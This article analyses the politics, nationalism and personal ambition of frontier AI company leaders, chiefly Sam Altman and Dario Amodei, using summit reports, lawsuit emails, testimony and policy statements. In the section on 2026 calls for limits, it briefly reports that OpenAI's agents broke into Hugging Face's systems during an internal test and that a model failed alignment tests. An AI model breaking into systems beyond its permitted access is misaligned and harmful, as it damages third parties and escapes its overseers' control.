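# Nationalism and political ambition among leaders of frontier AI companies

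## What counts as evidence of a leader's politics

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A small number of founders and chief executives run them, and many describe their work as service to a country or to an alliance of democracies. Elon Musk took a role in the US government in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI once considered running for governor of California. These leaders' views matter because the leaders help decide which governments get the models, which laws the companies lobby for and how much risk a company accepts to stay ahead of a rival. Their beliefs are hard to establish because almost everything they say in public also serves their companies.

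### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders ended their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, with a working lunch on AI, joined by about a dozen technology executives. Founders and heads of AI companies had never before joined G7 leaders in a working session, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Altman sat at President Donald Trump's right and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at his left, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat beside the host, President Emmanuel Macron. Axios' *New global order* adds that Altman, Amodei and Alexandr Wang of Meta each posed with Macron before the French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister usually sits.

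Five days before the lunch, the US government had barred all non-Americans from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and Anthropic had suspended both for every customer. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) describes the alarm this caused in Europe and Canada, whose governments saw that Washington could cut them off. Yet *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that nobody at the lunch raised the matter directly.

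Amodei asked for a US-led coalition of democracies that would control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Hassabis wanted a US-led international standards body, backed by the leading labs, that could revise its rules every quarter. Altman proposed an international forum for testing standards and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He called OpenAI "an American company" that would obey US law and said it recognised the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room.

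Observers drew different politics from these remarks. Axios took all three men to be urging Western powers to keep democracies dominant in AI. Manthorpe thought Altman was rejecting Amodei's coalition, because Altman said everyone on earth should benefit once guardrails were in place. Observers disagreed even more about Altman's line on ceding responsibilities. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, read it as a plea to keep companies from making the biggest decisions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute, likened Altman to "someone prepared to govern if the nations do not". His words fit both readings, and studying them more closely won't settle which is right.

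### The companies and their leaders

Eight companies in four countries make up the field at the end of 2026.

| Company | Home | Leader | At the Évian lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman, chief executive | Yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (owned by Google) | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Wang |
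| SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI | United States | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | Not listed |
| DeepSeek | China | Liang Wenfeng, founder | Not listed |
| Moonshot | China | Yang Zhilin, founder | Not listed |
| Mistral | France | Arthur Mensch, chief executive | Yes |

The guest list in Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* includes Mensch, whose company is much smaller than the American ones, but not Musk or anyone from a Chinese company. Bitter thinks this was deliberate and that the non-American members wanted their own AI companies at the summit because they regard dependence on the United States as a liability.

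These leaders differ in how much control they have over their companies, which affects what anyone can infer about their politics from company conduct. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so Meta's decisions are close to being his own. Wang works for Zuckerberg, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how he won Zuckerberg's trust. Hassabis runs a subsidiary, and he may have opposed a policy change that Google made. Liang and Yang work under a government that punishes open dissent, so outsiders can infer very little from their silence on a political question.

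### AI nationalism and four things people confuse with each other

AI nationalism is the view that a state should treat AI as a source of national power and favour its own companies. The term comes from *AI Nationalism*, a 2018 essay by Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would upset the economic and military balance between countries, and that governments would respond with an arms race and with protection for "national champions". He listed nine things a government could do, roughly from the most common to the rarest. The list starts with paying for university research, later includes becoming a key customer of domestic companies and then blocking foreign takeovers of them, and ends with nationalising them. He expected governments to use the rarer measures much more often.

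Other writers have defined the term more broadly or more narrowly. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) limits it to policies that hamper foreign-made AI, whether or not officials intend that, and treats the promotion of domestic AI separately. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, identifies AI nationalism mainly with talk of an arms race that only one country can win. Hogarth's broader definition is more useful for studying company leaders because it includes the favours a government does for its own firms. Chief executives whose companies stand to receive those favours have a reason to argue for AI nationalism even if they don't believe in it.

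Hogarth disliked much of what he forecast. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would become a global public good. He named OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction. Eight years later, its chief executive presented it to the G7 as an American company. Hogarth still favoured a defensive "AI patriotism" for smaller countries in the short term, and he thought Britain would be better off if DeepMind had stayed independent of Google.

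George Orwell's contrast between patriotism and nationalism helps separate four things that commentary on AI executives tends to confuse. One is love of country, which Orwell described as devotion to a place and a way of life that one has "no wish to force on other people". A person can love the United States in this sense and hold any opinion about chips or regulation.

Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies against authoritarian states reflects the belief that one political system should lead. In practice, this belief looks like American nationalism as long as the United States is both the strongest democracy and the home of the leading AI companies. An observer can learn whether a leader puts democracy or country first when the US government does something that the leader considers undemocratic.

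A leader may also invoke the national interest only as an argument. In 2018 Zuckerberg took notes into a Senate hearing with an answer ready in case anyone proposed breaking up his company: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." Hogarth quotes the line as a summary of how Washington would come to think. It also shows a chief executive preparing a patriotic reply to a commercial threat. He may have believed it too, but we can't tell from the notes. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found this kind of argument used more widely in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where speakers cast alternatives to their preferred rules as anything from unworkable to anti-American.

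Wanting political power only for oneself is not nationalism by Orwell's definition, because his nationalist seeks power "not for himself but for the nation". Signs of this personal ambition are running for office, taking a government post, giving money to candidates who will owe something in return, or trying to take over decisions that belong to elected officials. A seat at Évian is weak evidence, because France drew up the guest list, and the seating is better evidence of how much governments need these companies than of what the executives want.

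### Where the national argument has a price

Four policy terms come up often in this subject, and each involves an issue on which somebody stands to gain financially from a claim about the national interest.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI the term mostly means US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The June order against Anthropic applied the same kind of power to finished models. Chip controls hurt the companies that sell chips and help American AI developers by leaving their Chinese competitors with less computing power.

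An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Meta have all released such models. Companies that release them can present this as spreading their country's technology around the world, while companies that sell access to closed models can present it as arming an adversary.

Preemption means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies that don't want fifty sets of state rules have an obvious interest in it. They can also defend it in national terms, by saying that a patchwork of laws would slow the country down in its competition with China. Brookings sees the same motive behind the Évian proposals, because companies lose the advantages of a single large market if every country regulates AI differently.

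A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. An executive or a company can use one to spend millions of dollars supporting politicians who agree with them on the other three subjects.

### Ranking the evidence

Private documents disclosed in lawsuits are the best evidence of what a leader thought. Someone writing to a cofounder is usually trying to settle something with that cofounder, without a regulator or reporter in mind. Musk's suit against OpenAI made years of such messages public. But lawyers pick exhibits that damage the other side, and a founder writing to a rich backer may be making a sales pitch and bringing up whatever appeals to that backer. An old email is also evidence only of what its writer believed at the time.

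Conduct that lost a leader money, contracts or allies comes next. It is strong evidence because few people accept such losses for opinions they do not hold. It is weaker than a document as evidence of the leader's reasons. The leader may have misjudged the loss or expected a better reputation to make up for it, and telling a real sacrifice from an investment takes some knowledge of the company's business.

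Donation records and lobbying filings give exact sums and dates, and American law punishes false ones, but they don't record motives. A US lobbying report names the bills a company discussed with officials but need not include the company's position on them. Executives often give to both parties to keep access to politicians, and a super PAC can receive money from non-profits that do not name their own donors. A long run of filings is much better evidence than a single donation because it shows whether the money consistently supported a cause or went to whoever had won.

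Signed essays give a leader's considered position and reasoning, in words the leader chose. They are more useful as evidence when they are specific. If an executive writes that the government should ban a particular sale, readers can later check whether the company lobbied for the ban and what it did when the ban became inconvenient. They can't check general praise of freedom in this way. Both kinds of essay are written partly for officials, customers and possible recruits.

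Interviews and speeches rank lower, although a good interviewer can get someone to depart from prepared answers. Speakers adapt what they say to their listeners, so it is useful to compare what the same person told different audiences. Altman's remarks at Évian are among the weaker evidence of this kind because the press could not attend and the quotes come from excerpts that OpenAI released.

Second-hand accounts are the least reliable evidence, but they are often the only evidence of what leaders say in private meetings. Their quality varies, as the reports of Amodei's remarks show. Two people with knowledge of the talks told the broadcaster CNBC that he and Hassabis had called for a US-led coalition, and Manthorpe separately reported Amodei's call, so that claim is fairly secure. The claim that Amodei also wanted trade in chips to exclude China comes from one unnamed person, whose account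 reappears in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Anthropic declined to comment. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of Amodei's convictions compared with the essays he has published on the subject.

### Three explanations of national-interest talk

Even when a leader clearly and repeatedly presents the company's work as good for the country, there are three competing explanations. The leader may sincerely believe it. The talk may be commercial strategy, a respectable way to ask for contracts, lighter rules or measures that would hurt a competitor. Or the leader may be adapting to the current government, and would say something else under a different one. All three usually produce the same speeches, but they predict different behaviour in two situations.

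| Explanation | When conviction and profit conflict | When the government changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere conviction | The leader keeps the position and takes the loss | The position survives, even if the new government dislikes it |
| Commercial strategy | The leader drops the position or quietly narrows it | The position survives if it still pays; only the sales pitch changes |
| Adaptation to whoever governs | The leader does what pleases officials, at some expense if necessary | Positions and vocabulary move towards those of the new government |

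Commercial strategy and adaptation are easy to confuse because pleasing a government is often good business. They differ most when no money is at stake, since only someone who adapts has a reason to change course. In a small example from October 2026, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Trump had asked technology companies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Frank, 2026, *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*). The company had taken the name SpaceXAI only in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Adaptation accounts for this better than the other two explanations do, but renaming a company takes little effort and is too little evidence to judge Musk's politics as a whole.

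The second test can be applied between elections, because a government can reverse itself in office. The Trump administration had repeatedly called for a hands-off approach to AI, but by June 2026 it had set up voluntary safety testing for the biggest labs and placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) attributes the shift to the advance of the models themselves. An executive who began asking for safety standards at about the same time may therefore have been following Washington, or may have looked at the same models and drawn the same conclusion. A stated view is better evidence of what a leader believes if the leader held it while it was unwelcome.

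The profit test also has a weakness. A company that loses a contract may gain staff, customers and public trust, so a defender of the commercial explanation can nearly always find a hidden benefit behind a sacrifice. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models is open to this argument. Answering it depends on how large the loss was and what the leader could have known beforehand. If nobody at the time could reasonably have expected a net gain, the commercial explanation is weak.

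The statements made at Évian pass neither test. Amodei's call for American leadership could reflect conviction, since he made it five days after the American government had forced his best models offline. But strategy or flattery could also explain it, because Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department to get those models back, and Trump and his commerce secretary were both at the lunch. OpenAI's motives are no clearer. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that common standards under US leadership would help other countries keep their access to frontier models, but those countries are also OpenAI's customers.

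## Sam Altman: from a possible run for governor to "democratic AI"

Altman considered running for office before he led an AI company full time. In 2017 he was 32 and president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. He also co-chaired OpenAI, then a small non-profit, with Musk. Musk's lawsuit later made public what Altman's cofounders wrote to him that year, so we can compare his public statements about his ambitions with his colleagues' private questions.

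### The campaign of 2017

In May 2017 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in his newspaper column that Altman had asked him for advice and was "looking at running for governor in 2018". *Sam Altman Is Not Running for Governor of California* (Nusca, 2017) quotes the column at length. Brown had warned Altman that millionaires who pay for their own campaigns in California mostly enrich their consultants and lose. Altman replied that he would not run a traditional campaign and would reach voters through what Brown took to be data analysis.

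By July he was looking for other people to run. In *The United Slate*, Altman announced that he wanted to "find and support a slate of candidates" for the 2018 California elections, along with someone to lead a ballot initiative on affordable housing. Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley venture capitalist Sam Altman says he wants to recruit candidates* adds that he hoped for four candidates, possibly for governor, lieutenant governor, a big-city mayoralty and Congress, and would offer them seed money and technology. His ten principles included cheaper housing, single-payer healthcare, clean energy and tax reform. He also suggested a basic income for all Americans and higher taxes on property that was foreign-owned, empty or resold by investors for a quick profit. He proposed all this because he expected automation to change society as much as the industrial revolution had. He thought technology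 would make the country rich, but that the state had no plan for sharing the money. Apart from the tax on foreign owners, little in this left-leaning platform was nationalist.

It is unclear how close Altman came to running himself. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had no plans to run at the moment. RocaNews' *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* reports that a team spent six months working with focus groups to refine a platform for his own run. By that account, the United Slate began as his personal platform. Altman has always described less ambitious plans. When an interviewer at a conference in October 2017 asked whether he was running for governor, and then whether he was considering it, he said no both times. He later said that he lacked the experience to handle the thousands of things a governor must deal with and was unwilling to set AI aside for the job.

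In Axios' 2017 article *Sam Altman grapples with tech's political moment*, Altman pushed back on talk of a run but added that he had a policy of not discussing things he was going to do until he did them. His denials from that year therefore carry less weight than they normally would.

*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, includes a claim that he considered running for president. The Daily Beast's *AI Billionaire Sam Altman Considered White House Bid, Ex Claims* attributes the claim to Nathan Watters, Altman's high school boyfriend. Watters recalled a lunch in San Francisco in 2016 at which Altman said that if Hillary Clinton lost to Donald Trump, "I'm gonna run. I think I can win." Altman disputes having said this and denies ever wanting to be president. He would have reached the minimum age of 35 before the 2020 election. But the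 claim rests on one person's memory of a conversation nine years earlier, and even if Altman said it, he may not have intended to act on it. The evidence that he considered running for governor is much better, because he eventually confirmed it under oath.

### What his cofounders asked him

That same summer, OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control the organisation. They had concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would cost billions of dollars to build, and that a non-profit probably couldn't raise the money. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company and own a majority of its shares. Altman also wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

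On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, and Greg Brockman, who ran its engineering, emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want such control, but that the negotiation had shown them it was extremely important to him. Musk had assured them that they could always leave, but they answered that this would not constrain him, because once the company was really on its way to AGI it would matter much more than any individual in it.

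The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from this part of the email. Musk had been worried that Hassabis could create one at DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry and applied it to Musk as well. They wrote that if OpenAI's purpose was to prevent a dictatorship, it made no sense to choose a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he wanted to, especially when other structures were available. Their objection would have applied to anyone in Musk's position and did not depend on distrusting him.

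They were less sure what to make of Altman. They wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgments because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They couldn't see why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?"

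The email is better evidence of political ambition than anything Altman told a newspaper that year. Two colleagues who had worked with him since 2015 assumed he had political goals, and they had nothing to gain by inventing them. But they did not accuse him of using OpenAI to reach those goals; they were asking because they didn't know. They also credited him with having "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they, thinking about their own shares, had been ready to avoid the subject.

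Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about keeping it a non-profit. The published emails contain no answer from Altman to the question about politics. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman, had sometimes found their messages childish and wanted ten days away to think.

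Altman seems more flexible in Brockman's notes from that November, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), than he does in the email. He told the other two that his views on the company's structure were weakly held and that he cared most about keeping them motivated. If they would be unhappy in a non-profit, he was willing to work out a for-profit. A man determined to hold power on his own terms would probably have bargained harder. However, OpenAI chose which notes to release, and Altman might well have ended up leading the for-profit they were discussing.

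### The trial and what it left open

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had been as fixated on control as Altman said Musk was. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo showed Altman the 2017 email and asked which political goals it referred to. Altman answered, "I was thinking about running for governor at the time," California Insider reported.

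That sentence doesn't fit easily with what he said in 2017. In July of that year he said he had no plans to run, and in October he said he was not even considering it. But by his own sworn account, he was thinking about it around September, when his cofounders wrote to him. All three statements could be literally true if the idea came and went. I think it is more likely that he was keeping the option open and telling reporters as little as he could, as his stated policy would have led them to expect.

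Altman used his time on the stand mostly to describe Musk's ambitions. The founders had once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and died, and Musk had said it might pass to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment", according to KION. Molo attacked Altman's honesty, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that Molo could draw on testimony from several former OpenAI insiders, including Sutskever. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he believed he was a truthful person but was sure there had been times when he had not told the truth.

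*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, after which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or which of the two men had wanted power more.

### From Google to China

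OpenAI's founders hardly mentioned countries in their first emails. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose results would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he suggested that five people govern it, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates. The technology would serve "the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. That November, Brockman hoped to shift public discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

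Altman saw AI development as a race from the beginning, but his rival was a company rather than a country. He also thought a handful of well-meaning people could decide what was good for everyone, which shows a good deal of personal ambition but no nationalism.

China first came up in the correspondence in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and sketched a path in three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018 and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". Altman was not on that thread, so it shows only that two of his partners could imagine handing the work to the state. In a January 2018 email that Altman did receive, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI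 should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The slogan comes from Cold War arguments over whether to risk nuclear war to stop communism. Brockman meant that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a close race to AGI, since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died.

Altman's fullest public statement of the opposite emphasis was a July 2024 article in the Washington Post, "Who will control the future of AI?" He argued that either the United States and its allies would build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen their hold on power. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, he wanted more data centres, more electricity to run them, clearer rules on foreign investment and an international body to set norms, loosely like the organisation that governs internet domain names. He also wanted "commercial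 diplomacy", a policy of combining export controls with efforts to sell American AI to friendly countries.

Altman's reasoning was the same as in 2015: someone was going to build the technology, so it had better be "us". But the rival was now authoritarian governments rather than Google, and "us" meant the United States and its allies rather than a non-profit working for the world. OpenAI also now had a commercial arm, investors expecting returns and a need for computing power that no charity could have met. Almost everything on Altman's list would help it grow.

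OpenAI soon used the argument in other contexts. In the December 2024 post that published the old emails, it wrote that "it is critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The dispute, between an American company and an American businessman over the company's ownership structure, did not involve China.

### Selling democratic AI

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Altman joined the president and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres in the United States. He told Trump that the partners couldn't have done it without him. According to Fortune (2026), the partners planned to invest as much as $500 billion, and by September 2025 OpenAI had announced six American sites.

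In March OpenAI responded to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It asked for a federal policy that would relieve developers of hundreds of proposed state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with Washington. It also asked for the right to train models on copyrighted material, help with building data centres, more use of AI by government agencies and an export policy that would win other countries over to American systems. It justified these requests by citing the need to stay ahead of China, and described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state. Whatever the merits of competing with China, each request would also have saved OpenAI money or brought it customers. The copyright request is the clearest example, because American authors and publishers would bear the cost.

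On 7 May OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the US government. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate. OpenAI presented the programme as a way for countries to build on "democratic AI" instead of authoritarian versions. Two weeks later it announced the first partner, the United Arab Emirates, which is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

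The choice of Abu Dhabi suggests that "democratic AI" meant AI from an American supplier in practice, since Abu Dhabi was a strange place to start if the phrase meant AI that democracies govern. Altman argues that a technology carries its makers' values, so spreading the democratic version abroad is itself a security measure. An optimist could say that an Emirati data centre full of American chips is better than one full of Chinese chips. The Next Web points out that the friendly states in Altman's policy are also roughly OpenAI's market.

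OpenAI's approach to open-weight models fits the same pattern. The company had not released an open-weight language model for years when DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed how quickly a free Chinese model could spread. Within days, Altman admitted that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open models. In August the company released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and he said he was pleased that the world could now build on free American technology with democratic values. Yet OpenAI was missing from a later industry letter supporting American open models, which The Next Web found awkward. OpenAI gave up little by releasing two models while keeping its best ones closed, and one might have expected a company that saw foreign dependence on open Chinese models as a serious danger to sign the letter.

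### Trump, before and after

Altman's opinion of Trump changed more than any of his views on policy. In 2016 blog posts, he called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America" and wrote that anyone familiar with Germany in the 1930s would find Trump chilling to watch. In early 2017 he met Trump voters to find out what they thought, and he was careful to keep his opposition separate from his job at Y Combinator (YC). "The anti-Trump stuff, that's a Sam thing, not a YC thing," he told Axios.

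On 22 January 2025, the day after the Stargate announcement, Altman wrote on X that watching President Trump more carefully had changed his perspective on him, and that he wished he had done more of his own thinking. He expected to disagree with Trump on some things but thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways".

Altman had real complaints about the Democrats by the time he changed his position on Trump. The Information describes him as a once reliable Democratic donor who had grown disillusioned with President Joe Biden. But he didn't say what Trump had done to answer his 2016 objections, which were about Trump's character and the danger of dictatorship. He also made the change public when it was most useful to OpenAI. Of everything in his record, this change looks most like adapting to whoever is in power.

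He was less obedient afterwards than the post might suggest. Within months he was preparing to host a fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator. Moneywise's *'We don't understand why the CEO title is so important'* quotes a post from 4 July 2025 in which he called himself "politically homeless". He wrote that he had been a Democrat for most of his twenties but the party had moved away from his beliefs, and that he would rather hear candidates explain how everyone could have what billionaires have than how to get rid of billionaires. He also wrote that he was extremely proud to be American and that this mattered to him far more than any party.

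The post sounds more right-wing than the United Slate, but Altman's economic views had changed less than his tone. In 2017 he wanted technology to create prosperity and a new social contract to share it. In 2025 he called his position "techno-capitalism" and wanted people to make tons of money and then find ways to distribute the wealth widely. He had become less enthusiastic about basic income, and he has since talked about giving everyone a share in AI computing power or company equity. His pride in America could well be patriotism in Orwell's sense rather than nationalism.

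### Licensing, abandoned and partly restored

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and have the power to revoke licences. He wanted the rules to apply only above a capability threshold, so that they would not burden small companies. Critics suspected him of trying to protect OpenAI's lead, because established companies can meet licensing requirements more easily than newcomers can.

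Two years later, the day after OpenAI for Countries began, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. He wanted a single, light federal framework. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject approvals before release and instead fund testing at the Commerce Department.

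In 2025 Altman argued against tight restrictions on AI by citing the race with China. In an October 2026 interview with Politico, he based his argument on freedom. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) carries a condensed Chinese version of the interview. He said AI could go wrong in two ways: people could lose control of it, or a few companies or a single superpower could end up owning it because everyone else had accepted tight restrictions in the name of safety. He supported limits and testing for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result.

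That is close to his 2023 position, since he had always wanted to exempt weaker models. He reversed his position on the strongest ones. In 2023 he wanted an agency that could stop their release, but in June 2026 he wanted one that could test them and presumably publish the results. The models had not become less dangerous in the meantime, but OpenAI faced many more competitors and released models much more often, and the government in power now disliked regulation. Concern about concentrated power is also not an obvious reason to let the most powerful companies release their strongest models without permission.

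### Calling for limits in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Altman was asking for more restraint again. In July OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. In September he began to speak of "pacing" AI development. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. He admitted that this would have a downside. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing the technology responsibly.

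Altman took a broader view in a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, which *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers in detail. He said that no individual, company or state should get to use the strongest models to force its worldview on the rest of humanity. He also said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. He asked for common standards for testing and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and check that others were complying, and said the standards should support developers of both open and closed models.

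In the same week, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* set out the proposal in writing, with a section headed "The United States should lead". A country can lead the writing of standards without imposing a worldview, and Hassabis had asked for something similar at Évian. Still, readers of the document and listeners in the Security Council would have formed different ideas of how much Altman cared about American primacy. In the Politico interview, he said he wanted the United States to have the strongest models, the most computing power and the best rules, but he objected to the idea that only Americans should benefit. He thought chip controls reflected Cold War thinking, because a company can train a model in one country and send it to another over a network.

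He also said that being in a race was no reason to make rash decisions, although OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model. He told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. In October, he gave the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI had suspended after it fell short in the company's own alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions.

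The most demanding version came on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they looked at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, and called for limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and progress past each new threshold of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about the first principle, since a limit that can always rise may never stop anything. The second is more substantial. It would amount to the licensing system proposed in 2023 if a public body had to approve the safeguards, but would only be a promise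 if OpenAI judged them itself.

### Conviction, strategy or adaptation

Adaptation explains Altman's praise of Trump in January 2025 and part of his retreat from licensing. It doesn't explain the democratic AI argument, which he published while Biden was president, although by then both parties wanted to beat China and the argument was safe with either. It explains even less of what he did in the autumn of 2026. Altman acknowledged to Politico that Trump preferred to let companies police themselves, and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) set Altman's call for pacing beside Trump's insistence that he was not playing down the risks. When the White House obtained a voluntary safety accord from the companies, Altman called it "much better than nothing" (Stan, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, 2026) and said more would be needed. In the same month that Musk renamed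 his company, Altman told Politico that OpenAI had no plans to change its name to match Trump's preferred term, superintelligence, though he agreed that the word was more accurate.

Commercial strategy fits much more of the sequence. Licensing suited OpenAI when it had a long lead, and fast release suited it once that lead had shrunk. It came to see the value of open models after a competitor had given one away. It asked for help with data centres when it needed them, and its sales to the Pentagon gave it another reason to sound patriotic. The call for common standards came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems, when rules for every company would have hurt it less than rules aimed at it alone. Suspending GPT-6.1 Astra must have hurt OpenAI somewhat, but another break-in could have hurt it more, so we can't infer from the decision whether Altman would accept a loss for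 the sake of safety.

Some of his beliefs have nevertheless lasted more than a decade. In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he promised Musk that their project would "aggressively support all regulation". He was already tactical about it, and suggested delaying an open letter on regulation until the new lab was under way. His draft of OpenAI's founding announcement warned against AI "concentrated in the hands of the few", and he gave the Security Council the same warning eleven years later. The warning seems sincere in that he has long feared what other people would do with such power, but he has been less troubled by the prospect of having it himself, from the committee of five in 2015 to the dispute over the chief executive's title two years later.

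I therefore think his nationalism is less fundamental than these older beliefs. Altman may well love his country, and nothing in the record suggests otherwise. But he held his main conviction, that responsible people must build AGI before irresponsible ones do, for years before he tied it to the United States, and he did so when OpenAI needed American power, land and political support. The principles of November 2026 allow a more specific test of him. If a bill in Congress gives a government agency the authority to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's lobbyists will have to tell lawmakers whether to vote for it.

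## Dario Amodei: a coalition of democracies and chip export controls

Dario Amodei has set out his geopolitical views in writing more fully than Altman has. He led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Since October 2024 he has published long signed essays asking governments for specific policies, such as a ban on selling certain chips and limits on their own use of AI. Some of these policies would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which makes his motives harder to judge.

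### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is about the diseases and poverty that AI might end. The section on peace and government is less optimistic. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and autocrats depend on both.

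His "current guess" at a remedy was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. It would build bigger models quickly while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to the same equipment. It would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As other countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same deal than continuing to compete.

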